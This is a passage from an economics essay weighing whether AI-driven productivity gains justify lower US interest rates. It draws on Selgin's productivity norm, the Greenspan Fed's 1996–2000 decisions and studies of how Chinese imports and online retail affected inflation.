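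Total spending is a better test of this dispute than inflation, because both sides would expect low inflation. If prices should have fallen with productivity, as one side holds, spending should have grown only as fast as the workforce, or as the workforce and capital combined. Standard historical estimates show that spending in dollars grew a little over 3% a year between 1923 and 1929, while the workforce grew a little under 2%. By the workforce standard, money was loose enough for spending to grow a bit more than one percentage point a year too fast. This excess may have contributed to the stock boom, but it seems too small to have caused most of it, let alone the depression that followed.

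### The proposal to let prices fall

Selgin wants central banks to let the price level fall when productivity rises and to let it rise after a bad harvest or a war. He calls this a productivity norm. The central bank would still create more money if people began to hoard it, to keep demand steady and prevent the harmful deflation that comes from falling demand. Between 1948 and 1976, US total factor productivity grew about 2% a year. Selgin calculates that consumer prices would have roughly halved under the norm, but they nearly tripled.

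The idea predates inflation targeting. According to Selgin, as many well-known economists supported some version of it in the early 1930s as supported a constant price level. It lost support after economists turned their attention to full employment.

One of Selgin's arguments for the productivity norm is that fewer prices would have to change. If one of 100 equally important goods becomes half as expensive to make, its price halves under the norm and the other 99 stay the same. To keep the average price constant instead, the central bank would have to create money until the other 99 prices, and everyone's wages, rose by about 0.5%.

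The usual objections to deflation have less force when rising productivity causes it. If productivity rises 2% a year and prices fall 2%, pay in dollars can stay the same and still buy 2% more each year. The average worker doesn't need a pay cut, and the average borrower's payments don't grow relative to her pay.

But when average pay is flat, an employer who needs to lower one group's pay relative to another's often has to cut it in dollars. With 2% inflation and 2% productivity growth, average pay rises 4%, so the employer can give that group a smaller raise instead. Adopting the norm would also hurt people who had already borrowed. A household with a $2,000 monthly mortgage payment and $8,000 in monthly income spends 25% of its income on the loan. If its pay rises 4% a year, that share falls to 17% after ten years. If the Fed adopted the norm and pay stopped rising, the share would stay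 at 25%.

Lenders would gain what such borrowers lost, but under the norm they would also share the losses in bad times. *Some thoughts on Selgin’s productivity norm*, a post on the economist Scott Sumner's blog, uses the example of an asteroid that devastates the United States. If the Fed kept prices constant, holders of government bonds would lose no purchasing power while everyone else became poorer. Under the norm, prices would rise and bondholders would bear part of the loss.

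The hardest objection to answer is that interest rates can't go far below zero, since people can hold cash instead. Under the norm, a rise in productivity growth lowers inflation by the same amount. In the standard formula with a coefficient of one, it also raises the neutral real rate by that amount. The two effects cancel, so the neutral policy rate equals the rate of impatience, 0.5% in the earlier example, whether productivity grows 1% a year or 3%. The policy rate would always be low, as Warsh would like, but the Fed could cut it very little in a recession. In 2007 and 2008 it cut its rate by about five percentage points and still ran out of room to cut.

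Central banks could avoid some of these problems with a milder version. The post on Sumner's blog suggests aiming for wage growth of 2% a year, which would give inflation of about zero. The same formula would then give a neutral policy rate of 2.5%. That still leaves less room for cuts than a 2% inflation target, which would give a rate of 4% if productivity grew by 1.5%.

### A central bank with an inflation target

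The Fed can create as much money as it needs, which was impossible under the gold standard in 1880. A worldwide AI boom wouldn't lower prices for twenty years unless central banks allowed it. Wages are less flexible than they were before 1914, and households and governments owe more, so a fall in demand would now put more people out of work than it did then.

The older record is more useful for deciding how to respond if AI pushes inflation a little below 2% while output and employment are strong. Nothing in the years before 1914 suggests that this would be an emergency. The Fed could let inflation return to target over several years as pay caught up with productivity, without cutting rates sharply. It would have more reason to be patient if share prices and borrowing were already rising fast, as they were in the late 1920s. But if spending and employment were falling too, the low inflation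 would be the harmful kind that comes from weak demand, and the Fed should cut rates quickly while it still had room.

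## The historical record of the 1990s: the Federal Reserve and the computer boom

In 1996 unemployment was falling and pay was rising faster, yet inflation was drifting down. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chair, thought computers had made workers more productive than the official figures showed, and the FOMC did not raise its policy rate that year. Warsh is right that this patience worked. But the Fed never cut its rate because of productivity, and by 2000 Greenspan was citing faster productivity growth as a reason to raise it.

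Klein (2026) calculates in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* that output per hour grew 3.6% a year from the mid-1990s into the 2000s, up from 1.7% a year before. That left output per hour 14% above its earlier trend.

### What Greenspan noticed

Greenspan suspected a boom well before one began. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) quotes him suggesting at a December 1992 meeting that companies were starting to benefit from computers because they finally had useful software. He cited Microsoft's share price as evidence. In December 1995 he used Paul David's comparison between computers and electric motors, and said it would probably take five to ten years to know whether he was right.

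Between those two meetings, the FOMC raised its policy rate from 3% in early 1994 to 6% a year later. So Greenspan's faith in the new technology did not by itself keep rates low. In an interview with the bank Deutsche Morgan Grenfell (1997), Alan Blinder, the Fed's vice chair for part of that time, stressed that the 1994 increases had begun from a real rate of zero.

By August 1996 unemployment was down to 5.1%. Fed staff thought inflation would tend to rise if unemployment fell below a level somewhere between 5.5% and 6%. The productivity figures offered no comfort either. The St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026) compares the first estimates with the revised ones:

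| Productivity growth over four quarters | To the third quarter of 1995 | To the third quarter of 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Revised estimate | 1.6% | 2.5% |

On the first estimates productivity had almost stopped growing, whereas the revised figures show it speeding up.

At the FOMC's September 1996 meeting, Greenspan argued that the official productivity figures had to be wrong. As Wolman quotes him, stable prices alongside faster wage growth made sense "only if productivity is indeed rising a lot faster than our statistics indicate". Under the rough accounting rule for inflation, if pay rises 4%, prices rise 2% and measured productivity rises 0.5%, profit margins must shrink by 1.5 points a year. But companies were reporting healthy profits at the time. With steady margins, the same pay and price increases would imply productivity growth of about 2%.

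Greenspan also had some idea where the error was. At his request, the Fed economists Carol Corrado and Lawrence Slifman examined productivity sector by sector. In unincorporated service businesses, such as many law firms and medical practices, measured productivity had been falling by about half a percent a year for two decades. Greenspan later told the FOMC that in some of these industries the decline was about 2% a year. If that figure were right, workers in those industries would have produced about a third less per hour in the late 1990s than in the late 1970s.

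Statisticians measured these firms' revenue fairly well, so Fed economists suspected the error was in the price indexes. If a law firm's revenue rises 5% and the index shows fees rising 5%, its output appears flat. If fees really rose only 3%, its output grew about 2%.

The American Prospect has objected that this can't explain why the economy had more room to grow. If statisticians understated productivity, they also understated output, so the gap between actual and potential output was no different. That is correct, and an error that had lasted twenty years also could not explain why inflation behaved unusually in 1996. Greenspan's argument required productivity growth to have sped up recently. His evidence was rising profits and what executives told him, and the revised figures support him. His case also depended on firms' labour costs per unit of output, not on the output gap. Unemployment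 could keep falling without pushing those costs up.

### The decision to hold

On 24 September 1996 the FOMC voted 11 to 1 to keep the policy rate at 5.25%. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1996) record the doubts about the productivity data, but members had other reasons for not raising the rate. The economy seemed to be slowing after a very strong second quarter. Competition was preventing firms from passing on higher labour costs, and workers who feared for their jobs were not pressing hard for raises. Members also thought the policy rate was already close to where it should be in the longer run, so any rise in inflation would probably be small and gradual.

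Gary Stern, president of the Minneapolis Fed, dissented because tight labour markets had usually led to higher inflation in the past. A few others said they could have supported a small increase. Even the majority thought inflation was more likely to rise than to fall, so the FOMC's instructions to its staff stated a leaning towards a higher rate. The minutes mention no proposal to cut the rate.

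In March 1997 the FOMC raised the federal funds rate by a quarter of a point to 5.5%, and kept it there until the autumn of 1998. Inflation was falling, so the real rate rose by much more than a quarter of a point. The real rate was a little over 2% in 1996, when consumer prices were rising about 3% a year. The St. Louis Fed puts it at around 3% in 1997. It was close to 4% in 1998, when inflation was between 1% and 2%.

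The Fed could have cut its rate to keep the real rate from rising, as it had done once before. The Federal Reserve (1996) told Congress that the FOMC cut the rate in December 1995 partly because lower inflation would otherwise have raised the real rate just as growth seemed to be slowing. That decision is the decade's closest precedent for the cuts Warsh has argued for, but the FOMC was worried about a weak economy at the time. In 1997, when the economy was strong and inflation was still falling, the FOMC let the real rate rise.

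Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed soon afterwards. The FOMC then cut the rate by a total of 0.75 percentage points, to 4.75%, because it feared that the damage would spread through the financial system, not because of productivity.

### Broaddus's case for higher rates

Al Broaddus, president of the Richmond Fed, thought the FOMC was drawing the wrong conclusion from the boom. In May 1997 he asked his colleagues to suppose that productivity growth had picked up and that everyone trusted the Fed to control inflation. He argued that workers and firms would then borrow against the income they expected, and that only a higher real interest rate would make some of them postpone spending. He accepted that faster productivity growth might ease the labour market's pressure on prices, but thought the real rate would have to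 rise anyway.

He drew on work by economists at his own bank. Marvin Goodfriend and Robert King wrote in 1997 that real interest rates would have to rise by at least as much as trend productivity growth, even if the economy was not overheating.

Wolman's figures allow a rough check of whether the Fed did what Goodfriend and King recommended. Productivity growth in nonfinancial corporations averaged 1.9% a year from 1971 to 1995 and 3.1% over the next four years, an increase of 1.2 percentage points. If the 1996 real interest rate of a little over 2% was right for the old trend, a rate of about 3.5% was right for the new one. The actual real rate was around 3% in 1997 and close to 4% in 1998. So the Fed more or less followed the recommendation, although the real rate rose mostly because inflation fell.

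A standard model that Thomas Laubach and John Williams developed in 2003 also shows the neutral rate rising, by a full percentage point to above 3.5% in 2000, according to Yung in *AI Boom Complicates Fed's Path To Lower Rates*. This is weaker support than it looks, because the model assumes that the neutral rate depends on trend growth.

Broaddus was less successful as a forecaster. He expected inflation to rise and dissented twice in late 1997 in favour of higher rates, but inflation kept falling. In May 1998 he admitted the mistake and turned to the bond market for evidence. He reasoned that capital is most valuable at the start of an investment boom, so short-term real rates should be higher than long-term ones. They were about equal, which suggested to him that the Fed was holding the short-term rate too low. This inference was shaky because long-term rates usually include some compensation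 for risk, which could have hidden the gap he expected.

### How Greenspan came round

In 1998 Greenspan began paying more attention to demand. In June he described a "virtuous circle" in which faster productivity growth raised expected profits and share prices, and shareholders then spent more. At first he saw this as mostly good news. But the Fed's staff simulated a boom in which productivity growth rose by one percentage point for ten years, and found that the reduction in inflation was temporary and that real interest rates had to rise.

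By May 1999 Greenspan was telling the FOMC that demand was outgrowing productivity. He still opposed the immediate rate increase that Broaddus wanted, but the FOMC began raising the rate in June. Over the next year it raised it by a total of 1.75 percentage points, to 6.5%. The first 0.75 points only reversed the emergency cuts of 1998.

Anderson and Kliesen also trace how the Fed staff's estimate of trend productivity growth changed. The table sets it beside the policy rate.

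| FOMC meeting | Staff estimate of trend productivity growth | Policy rate after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| May 1998 | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| March 1999 | 1.9% | 4.75% |
| May 1999 | 2.25% | 4.75% |
| February 2000 | 3% | 5.75% |
| March 2000 | 3.2% | 6% |
| August 2000 | 3.5% | 6.5% |

From early 1999, the Fed raised its rate as it became more convinced of the boom. In May 2000 Greenspan proposed a half-point increase, twice the usual size, although he saw remarkably little sign of inflation. He said he wasn't worried about moving quickly because productivity was probably still accelerating, and that in these conditions "real long-term interest rates have to rise". Broaddus had been making much the same argument for three years.

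In June 2000 the Fed governor Edward Gramlich suggested that the Fed might already have raised rates enough. He calculated that 2% inflation and a long-run real rate of about 4% implied a neutral policy rate of at least 6%. The economy went into recession in March 2001, after share prices had fallen sharply. By January 2002 the policy rate was 1.75%.

Klein takes the opposite view. He thinks monetary policy was probably too loose during the boom, which made the investment surge less sustainable and helped cause the later housing bubble. His case is strongest for early 1999, when the emergency cuts were still in place and the real rate was a little under 3%. Policy in 2000 is harder to judge because the real rate depends on the measure of inflation. It was about 3% based on all consumer prices, which were rising between 3% and 4% a year, and nearer 4% if food and energy are left out. The Laubach-Williams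 estimate of the neutral rate lies between the two, so policy could have been either slightly loose or slightly tight.

### Other reasons for low inflation

Factors other than productivity also did much to keep inflation down. In 1998 the economist Robert Gordon attributed much of the good performance to a run of favourable price changes. Imports, food and energy had become relatively cheap, computer prices were falling faster, medical costs were growing more slowly, and statisticians had changed how they measured inflation. Blinder and Janet Yellen, who were both on the Fed's board in the mid-1990s, also gave luck of this kind a large role in their 2001 book *The Fabulous Decade*.

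The dollar rose by roughly a quarter against the currencies of US trading partners between 1995 and 1998, which made imports cheaper. Greenspan (1997), in *Testimony before U.S. Senate Budget Committee*, called imports a "safety valve" for an economy with little spare capacity. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 then lowered the prices of oil and other commodities and left Asian factories with goods to sell cheaply abroad. By early 1999 Greenspan was comparing global competition to the gold standard, because competition capped the prices firms could charge and so limited the raises they could afford.

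Some of the disinflation came from changes in how inflation was measured. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Federal Open Market Committee Meeting* (November 1996) includes a staff estimate that new methods had already lowered measured consumer price inflation by about 0.2 percentage points and would lower it by another 0.3 points by 1998. Michael Moskow, president of the Chicago Fed, asked whether core inflation, which excludes food and energy, would have been drifting up without these changes. The Fed's research director said yes. Core consumer price inflation fell from about 3% in 1995 to about 2.3% in 1998, so better measurement may account for most of the decline.

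Even so, inflation was lower than expected. Fed staff had expected it to rise because unemployment had fallen well below the level they considered safe, so even flat inflation would have been a surprise. At the same meeting, the San Francisco Fed's president reported that standard equations had predicted much higher inflation than had occurred.

Congress and the White House also helped. The federal budget went from a deficit of more than 4% of GDP in 1992 to a surplus in 1998. A member of the Shadow Open Market Committee, a group of economists who review the Fed's decisions, argued that lower government purchases had freed resources for more productive private use. Less government borrowing also tends to lower the neutral rate, so the boom might have pushed real rates up further if the deficit had not disappeared.

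The boom lowered inflation because pay was slow to catch up with productivity. Laurence Ball and Robert Moffitt argued in 2001 that this lag let unemployment fall further without raising inflation. In 1998, for example, hourly compensation in nonfinancial corporations rose 4% and productivity rose 3.8%, so unit labour costs rose only 0.2%. Greenspan had also attributed low inflation to workers' fear of losing their jobs to new technology, but by 1999 he thought that fear had, if anything, eased.

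Events in 1999 and 2000 help separate these causes. Productivity was growing as fast as ever, yet inflation rose. Core inflation on the PCE index, the Fed's preferred measure, rose by about half a percentage point in the year after May 1999 and kept climbing until the recession was well under way (Furman 2026, *The real Greenspan lesson for Warsh on inflation*). Laurence Meyer, a Fed governor, had warned in October 1999 that oil, imports and employee benefits would stop getting cheaper or start to cost more. This suggests that the very low inflation of 1998 was due in good part to temporary luck.

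But core inflation started that climb from below 1.5% and only reached about 2%, even though unemployment had fallen to around 4%. Without the productivity boom, it would probably have gone higher. The boom seems mainly to have allowed several years of low unemployment with only a modest rise in inflation, rather than pushing inflation down.

### The lesson people draw in 2026

Warsh bases his version on 1996. In remarks quoted in Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates*, he said Greenspan's patience gave the country a stronger economy and more stable prices, and predicted that central banks would soon face the same decision. The economist Dario Perkins complained to Fortune (2026) that Warsh and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, talk only about the "dovish 1995/96 version of Greenspan" and leave out Greenspan's rate increases in 1999 and 2000.

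Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, went further in the Financial Times, calling Warsh's account "largely wrong". He agrees that Greenspan spotted the boom early and that it may well have slowed inflation at first. But the Fed then had to raise rates, and Furman thinks it may have to do so again if AI produces rapid productivity gains. He expects any good reason to cut rates to come from bad news, such as a weaker job market.

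After Greenspan's death in 2026, CSIS's *The Greenspan Lesson for the AI Race* warned that the Fed could make the mistake he avoided, missing a productivity boom in its data and raising rates when it shouldn't. The Atlantic Council's *The Greenspan legacy* puts more emphasis on the risk that copying his patience would repeat the Fed's error of 2021, when it waited too long to raise rates and inflation went on to exceed 9%. Which error is more likely depends on how closely conditions match those of 1996.

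According to Axios, Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee asked in May 2026 whether the present was more like 1995, when productivity growth was speeding up and few people knew it, or 1999, when everyone knew and share prices reflected it. The table uses 1996 for the earlier case because that is when the FOMC made the decision Warsh admires.

| | September 1996 | June 1999 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
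| Inflation | Consumer prices up about 3% a year, core inflation falling | Consumer prices up about 2% a year, core inflation starting to rise | Above the 2% target for almost six years |
| Policy rate | 5.25% | 4.75% before the first increase | 3.75% to 4% |
| Real policy rate | A little over 2% | A little under 3% | Below 2% |
| Federal budget | Deficit of about 1.4% of GDP | Surplus of about 1.3% of GDP | Deficit of nearly 6% of GDP |
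| Trade | Rising dollar, cheaper imports | Import and oil prices turning up | Higher tariffs |
| Productivity boom | Few people had noticed | Widely known | Widely expected |

The difference in inflation is smaller than people often assume. Yung reports that inflation was below 2% in the 1990s, but consumer prices were rising about 3% a year when Greenspan persuaded the FOMC to wait. The PCE index was rising more slowly, and the Fed had no official 2% target then. More importantly, core inflation was already falling. Greenspan was trying to explain good inflation figures he already had, whereas Warsh has been predicting that inflation will fall.

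The other rows are mostly evidence against lower rates. The deficit now adds to demand and tariffs add to costs, whereas in the 1990s budget cuts reduced demand and cheap imports reduced costs. Klein observes that following Greenspan's example would mean raising interest rates well above their 2026 levels. However, most estimates of the neutral rate are lower now than they were in the 1990s, so a real rate of 2% may restrain the economy more than it did then. Even so, few estimates are low enough for the experience of the 1990s to support a stimulative policy.

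Expectations in 2026 look like those of 1999. Companies are investing heavily, and share prices already reflect expectations of large gains. Goolsbee calls this behaviour "counting-the-chickens" and gave the example of Cedar Rapids, Iowa, where data centres have caused a shortage of workers who install heating and cooling systems.

The productivity figures are harder to compare. Furman notes that productivity grew 3.9% in the year before Greenspan spoke about the boom in May 1999, but only 1.9% in the year before his own column of February 2026. Wolman uses a narrower measure, productivity at nonfinancial corporations, which grew 3.8% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. If Wolman's measure is the better guide, the US economy may already be having a productivity boom, though not necessarily because of AI. If Furman's is better, people are spending as they did in 1999, but without the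 productivity growth that kept inflation modest then.

Greenspan's argument would apply again if wages were rising faster while inflation fell and profit margins held steady. That combination would suggest official figures were missing a productivity gain. The Fed would then have a good reason to skip a planned rate increase, as it did in 1996.

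## Price studies of globalization and online shopping

Cheap imports helped hold US inflation down in the late 1990s, and they increased greatly after China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. This is the closest precedent for what Warsh expects from AI. The cost of supplying a wide range of goods fell for many years, and economists have price data detailed enough to measure the effect. Toys, clothes and televisions became much cheaper, but most estimates of the resulting reduction in US inflation are between zero and 0.3 percentage points a year.

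### How trade with China changed US prices

Imports respond to prices as well as affecting them. If Americans want more garden furniture, shops raise its price and also order more from China. Someone who compared imports with prices might conclude that Chinese imports make furniture more expensive. To avoid this mistake, economists look for increases in imports that American demand did not cause.

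Jaravel and Sager (2019), in *What Are the Price Effects of Trade?*, used two increases in Chinese exports to estimate the effect of trade on US prices. The first followed Congress's decision in October 2000 to remove the threat of higher tariffs on Chinese goods, tariffs that would have been higher for some products than for others. The second was the growth in Chinese exports of particular products to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan, which American tastes could not have caused. Using the confidential records behind the US consumer price index, which cover everything households buy except housing, they found that when China's share of the US market for a product rose by one percentage point, the product's price fell 1.91% compared with less exposed products. The two methods separately gave 2.23% and 1.44%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Prices in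 France, where Congress's decision had changed nothing, did not react in the same way.

An effect of 1.91% is about ten times what standard trade models predict. Those models assume that firms don't adjust their profit margins to meet new competition. But Jaravel and Sager found that American-made goods accounted for 44% to 85% of the fall in prices. Lower wages can't explain this, because labour is such a small part of the cost of these goods that pay would have had to fall by about 20%. American firms seem mainly to have accepted lower margins. Prices fell most where a few domestic firms had dominated the market and China's share was still small.

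Auer and Fischer (2008), in *The Effect of Trade with Low-Income Countries on U.S. Industry*, predicted which of 325 US manufacturing industries would face more competition from China, Mexico, India and six other countries between 1997 and 2006. They based this on the fact that when a poor country with plenty of workers grows, its exports grow most in industries that need a lot of labour. For each 1% of a US market that the nine countries gained, American producers' prices fell 3.1%. The estimate in the published version, *The effect of low-wage import competition on U.S. inflationary pressure* (2010), is 2.35%. Overall, by a rough estimate, trade with these countries lowered producer price inflation in US manufacturing by about two percentage points a year.

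The two teams disagree about why American producers charged less. Auer and Fischer attribute most of the fall in prices to higher productivity in the industries that faced competition, and only a little to lower margins. Productivity gains can lower prices for longer than margin cuts can, because a firm can keep becoming more efficient after its margin can't shrink any further.

Mary Amiti, Mi Dai, Robert Feenstra and John Romalis estimated that China's entry into the WTO lowered US manufacturing prices by 7.6% between 2000 and 2006, or a little over 1% a year. They attributed most of this to the cuts China made, as part of the deal, to its own tariffs on the parts and materials its factories imported. Their price index also counts the benefit of having more products to choose from, so an ordinary index would show a smaller fall.

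Three Fed economists, Kamin, Marazzi and Schindler, had found much smaller effects in 2004. In *Is China "Exporting Deflation"?*, they compared categories of imports in which China's share had grown at different speeds. They estimated that China's growing share had taken about 0.8 points a year off US import price inflation since 1993, but they found no significant effect on the prices American producers charged. However, they did not separate out the imports that strong American demand had drawn in. When Auer and Fischer skipped that step with their own data, the effect on producer prices disappeared too, and sometimes changed sign. The later studies are therefore more convincing about American producers' prices.

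The formula used to calculate a price index can also make the data misleading. Japan's import price index fell almost 9% between 1992 and 2002, as the country slid into deflation, and some people blamed China. Weinstein and Broda recalculated the index in *Exporting Deflation?* using the type of formula that Japan used for consumer prices, and the fall almost disappeared.

### Why the effect on inflation is smaller

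A study might estimate the effect of Chinese competition by comparing the prices of toys, which face it, with the prices of haircuts, which don't. If toy prices fall 3% and haircut prices rise 1%, the study will put the effect at 4 percentage points. It would get the same result if toy prices stayed level and haircut prices rose 4%. The comparison measures how much cheaper toys became relative to haircuts, but not how much the average of the two prices changed, which is what inflation measures. It leaves out anything that affects all prices equally, including the Fed's response to cheap imports.

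Auer and Fischer give this warning about their own results. Jaravel and Sager calculate that by 2007 trade with China was saving the typical US household about $1,500 a year, but they assume that this trade did not affect prices in general.

Frederic Mishkin, then a Fed governor, reviewed the evidence on overall inflation in *Globalization, Macroeconomic Performance, and Monetary Policy* (2008). He reported that Kamin and his co-authors had found that Chinese manufactures lowered US import price inflation by about one percentage point a year, but consumer price inflation by only about 0.1 points in the short run and somewhat more over time. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put the effect of trade with developing countries at 0.2 to 0.3 points.

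Even those figures leave out the effect on commodity prices, which rose as the factories making cheap goods bought more raw materials. Between 2004 and 2006, developing Asia accounted for about 40% of the growth in world demand for oil and more than 70% of the growth for copper and zinc. The OECD economists estimated that once higher commodity prices were included, globalization had lowered inflation by between zero and a quarter of a percentage point.

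The table lists the estimates from the narrowest set of prices to the broadest.

| Prices | Estimated effect of trade with China or other low-wage countries |
|---|---|
| One type of consumer product | 1.91% lower for each point of market share China gains |
| US manufacturers' prices | About 2 points a year lower |
| US import prices | 0.8 to 1 point a year lower |
| All US consumer prices | 0.1 to 0.3 points a year lower |
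| All consumer prices, allowing for dearer commodities | 0 to 0.25 points a year lower |

Arithmetic accounts for much of the difference. Suppose imported goods make up 5% of household spending and their prices fall 4% a year. This directly takes 0.2 percentage points off inflation. If all other prices rise 2%, they add 1.9 points, so inflation is 1.7%. To get it back to 2%, the Fed only has to let the other prices rise 2.3%. After ten years the imported goods cost a third less, which shoppers would notice, but few would notice the extra 0.3% a year on everything else.

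US prices roughly followed this pattern between 2000 and 2019. The prices of goods other than food and energy hardly changed over the whole period, while services prices rose nearly 3% a year and overall inflation averaged about 2% a year.

Kamin and colleagues also estimated how much China could lower world inflation if central banks didn't respond. If total spending is fixed, prices fall in proportion to the extra output. China produced about 5% of world output and its productivity was growing about 6% a year, so it would have lowered annual world inflation by 0.3 percentage points. By the same rule, an AI boom that raised annual US productivity growth by half a point, the median in the BIS's survey of forecasts, would lower US inflation by half a point. That is larger than China's effect but still small enough for the Fed to offset.

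### The dispute between Rogoff and Ball

Between the early 1990s and 2003, average inflation around the world fell from 30% to 4%. Kenneth Rogoff, then the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, thought globalization was one of the main reasons. In *Globalization and Global Disinflation* (2003), he argued that it had lowered inflation by changing what central banks had to gain from inflation, rather than by making goods cheaper.

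Firms with little competition charge high prices and produce less than they could. A central bank can raise output for a while by allowing more inflation than people expected. People learn to anticipate this and raise their wages and prices accordingly, so the economy ends up with high inflation and no extra output. In the simplest version of Rogoff's model:

average inflation = preferred inflation + temptation ÷ weight on inflation

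Temptation is the amount by which output falls short of what a fully competitive economy would produce, and the weight measures how much the central bank dislikes inflation compared with lost output. With a preferred inflation rate of 2%, a temptation of 2 and a weight of 1, inflation averages 4%. If foreign competition halves the temptation, inflation averages 3% for as long as the competition lasts. Competition also makes prices more flexible, so surprise inflation raises output less and the central bank has even less reason to create it. A productivity surprise, by contrast, lowers inflation only temporarily in this model.

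Three years later, *Has Globalization Changed Inflation?* (Ball, 2006) asked whether globalization had lowered long-run inflation, changed how inflation behaves or delivered large favourable shocks. Ball's answers were "no, no, and no". The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, summarised his reasons in a 2007 article with the same title. Cheap imports change relative prices, whereas the overall price level depends on monetary policy. Trade had also been growing slowly for decades, and grew no faster than usual when inflation fell. Finally, economic booms were raising inflation by less than they used to, whereas they should have raised it by more if prices had become more flexible, as Rogoff believed.

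That last point, which Mishkin also makes, is a serious problem for Rogoff's theory. But the two held similar views on cheap goods. Rogoff's 2003 paper already treats relative prices as secondary. *Globalization and Monetary Policy* (2006), from the newsletter Monetary Policy Insights, reports that by 2006 he considered it very naive, if central banks meet their inflation targets, to ask whether China exports deflation.

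The remaining question is how long a change in relative prices can affect inflation before other prices catch up. Ball accepted that large, sudden changes such as the oil price increases of the 1970s had moved inflation, but thought gradual ones were unlikely to. Mishkin thought the effect could last for a considerable time if the category of goods was important enough. Auer and Fischer offer some support for Mishkin. They point out that import competition produces a few very large price cuts. Shoppers spend the money they save on many other things, so each seller sees only a small rise in demand and may not raise its prices for months, which keeps average inflation lower in the meantime.

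Mishkin's position seems the most reasonable. It fits what happens when pay lags behind productivity, and central banks need time to notice lower inflation and respond. Warsh would therefore get slightly lower inflation for a few years at most.

Rogoff's theory could in principle give him more, but only if AI made the Fed less tempted to tolerate inflation. The Fed's public 2% target already reduces that temptation, so AI has less of it to remove. A chair who expects AI to hold inflation down may even be more tempted, because low interest rates will look safer to him than they are.

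### Spare capacity abroad and the shock of the 2020s

Globalization might also have changed what causes inflation. If American demand rises while factories in Asia are idle, importers can get more goods without paying much more. In *The globalisation of inflation*, Auer, Borio and Filardo (2017) found that idle capacity abroad affected inflation at home largely through supply chains, in which firms buy parts and services from other countries. They noted in a VoxEU column that no single central bank controls such global conditions.

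Forbes (2019), in *Inflation Dynamics*, found that a common global factor accounted for 27% of the variation in consumer price inflation across rich countries in the early 1990s and almost 57% by 2015–17. In the later period, it accounted for only about half as much of the variation in wage growth and in core inflation. Adding oil and commodity prices, exchange rates, spare capacity abroad and supply chains to a standard model reduced its typical error for consumer price inflation by 0.34 percentage points over the previous decade, but hardly improved its account of wages or core inflation.

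Trade mostly affected the volatile parts of inflation, while wages and the prices of services still depended on conditions at home. This is a reason to think AI could affect inflation more than trade did, because AI can do office work that firms could not import.

Forbes also warned that a breakdown in supply chains could suddenly raise inflation. The pandemic soon disrupted those chains, and in February 2022 US prices for goods other than food and energy were about 12% higher than a year earlier. These goods make up roughly a fifth of the consumer price index, so they directly added about 2.5 percentage points to inflation, a shock large and sudden enough for Ball's exception to apply.

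The episode is poor evidence about globalization alone, since governments were also sending people money and interest rates were near zero. The aftermath is more informative. By the end of 2023, supply chains had recovered, the Fed had raised its rate by more than five percentage points, and goods prices had stopped rising, even though governments were restricting trade more than before the pandemic. Prices of services were still rising about 5% a year because wages had gone up. A sudden change in the cost of goods can therefore dominate inflation for a year or two, but inflation after that depends heavily on wages.

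More recently, China has sent other countries many of the goods it used to sell to the United States. Goldman Sachs estimated in July 2026 that this, together with China's weaker demand for imports, had lowered inflation since 2024 by about one percentage point in Japan and the euro area, but by only 0.2 points in Canada, which buys less from China (Semafor reported the estimates). If these are totals over about two years, the effect in Japan and the euro area is around half a point a year, well above the estimates for the United States in the 2000s. Kamin has told the trade journal AJOT that cheap Chinese exports have a larger effect now than when he wrote his Fed paper. His own arithmetic implies the same, since China's share of world output has risen from about a twentieth to about a sixth. China's weaker demand for imports also adds to the disinflation, whereas in the 2000s its demand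 for commodities cancelled much of it.

### Online shopping

In late 2025 Warsh compared AI's effect on inflation to the internet's. Austan Goolsbee had measured part of the internet's effect before he joined the Chicago Fed. In *Internet Rising, Prices Falling* (2018), he and Klenow used sales data that large retailers share with the software company Adobe. The data covered about two million products a month from January 2014 to September 2017, in categories that make up 19% of the US consumer price index. Online prices fell 1.6% a year, while the official index for the same categories fell 0.3% a year.

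That gap of 1.3 points a year is large for those products, but it would have lowered overall inflation by only about 0.25 points a year even if households had bought everything in those categories online. Online shops actually had about 10% of all retail sales at the time. Competition from them may also have forced ordinary shops to lower their prices, which comparing online and official prices can't measure.

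New products mattered even more than falling prices. About half of online spending went on products the same retailer had not sold the year before. A standard price index follows the same item from month to month, so it misses the benefit of better items that replace old ones. Goolsbee and Klenow estimate that this benefit, excluding clothing, was worth another 1.5 to 2.5 points a year, depending on how similar the new products were to the old ones.

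Price indexes could miss many of AI's benefits. Someone who gets a free medical explanation from a chatbot instead of searching the web for an hour is better off, but no price in the index has fallen. The Fed targets measured inflation, so benefits that statisticians miss would not bring inflation any closer to 2%.

Cavallo (2018), in *More Amazon Effects*, focuses more on how online competition changes the way shops set prices. Lower margins can reduce inflation only temporarily. If a shop pays $70 for an item and cuts its price from $100 to $93 over five years, the price falls by about 1.4% a year, but the shop can't keep cutting it for long. Cavallo argues that a change in pricing habits can affect inflation for much longer.

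Retailers that sell both online and in shops changed about 15% of their prices each month in 2008–10 and almost 30% in 2014–17, according to the NBER's *e-Commerce and the Pricing Behavior of Traditional Retailers*. The time a typical price lasted therefore fell from nearly seven months to between three and four. Retailers also became more likely to charge the same price everywhere in the country. As a result, they passed on more of the changes in fuel prices and exchange rates to shoppers.

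AI pricing software will probably speed up price changes further. Shops would then pass on lower costs sooner, but also tariffs and higher energy prices. Inflation would respond faster to both kinds of shock, but there is no reason to expect it to be lower on average.

### The saving glut and the AI build-out

Inflation and interest rates were both low in the globalization years, but the low interest rates had a cause separate from cheap goods. China and other exporters earned more abroad than they spent, and lent much of the difference to the United States, often by buying government bonds. Ben Bernanke, then a Fed governor, called this the global saving glut in 2005.

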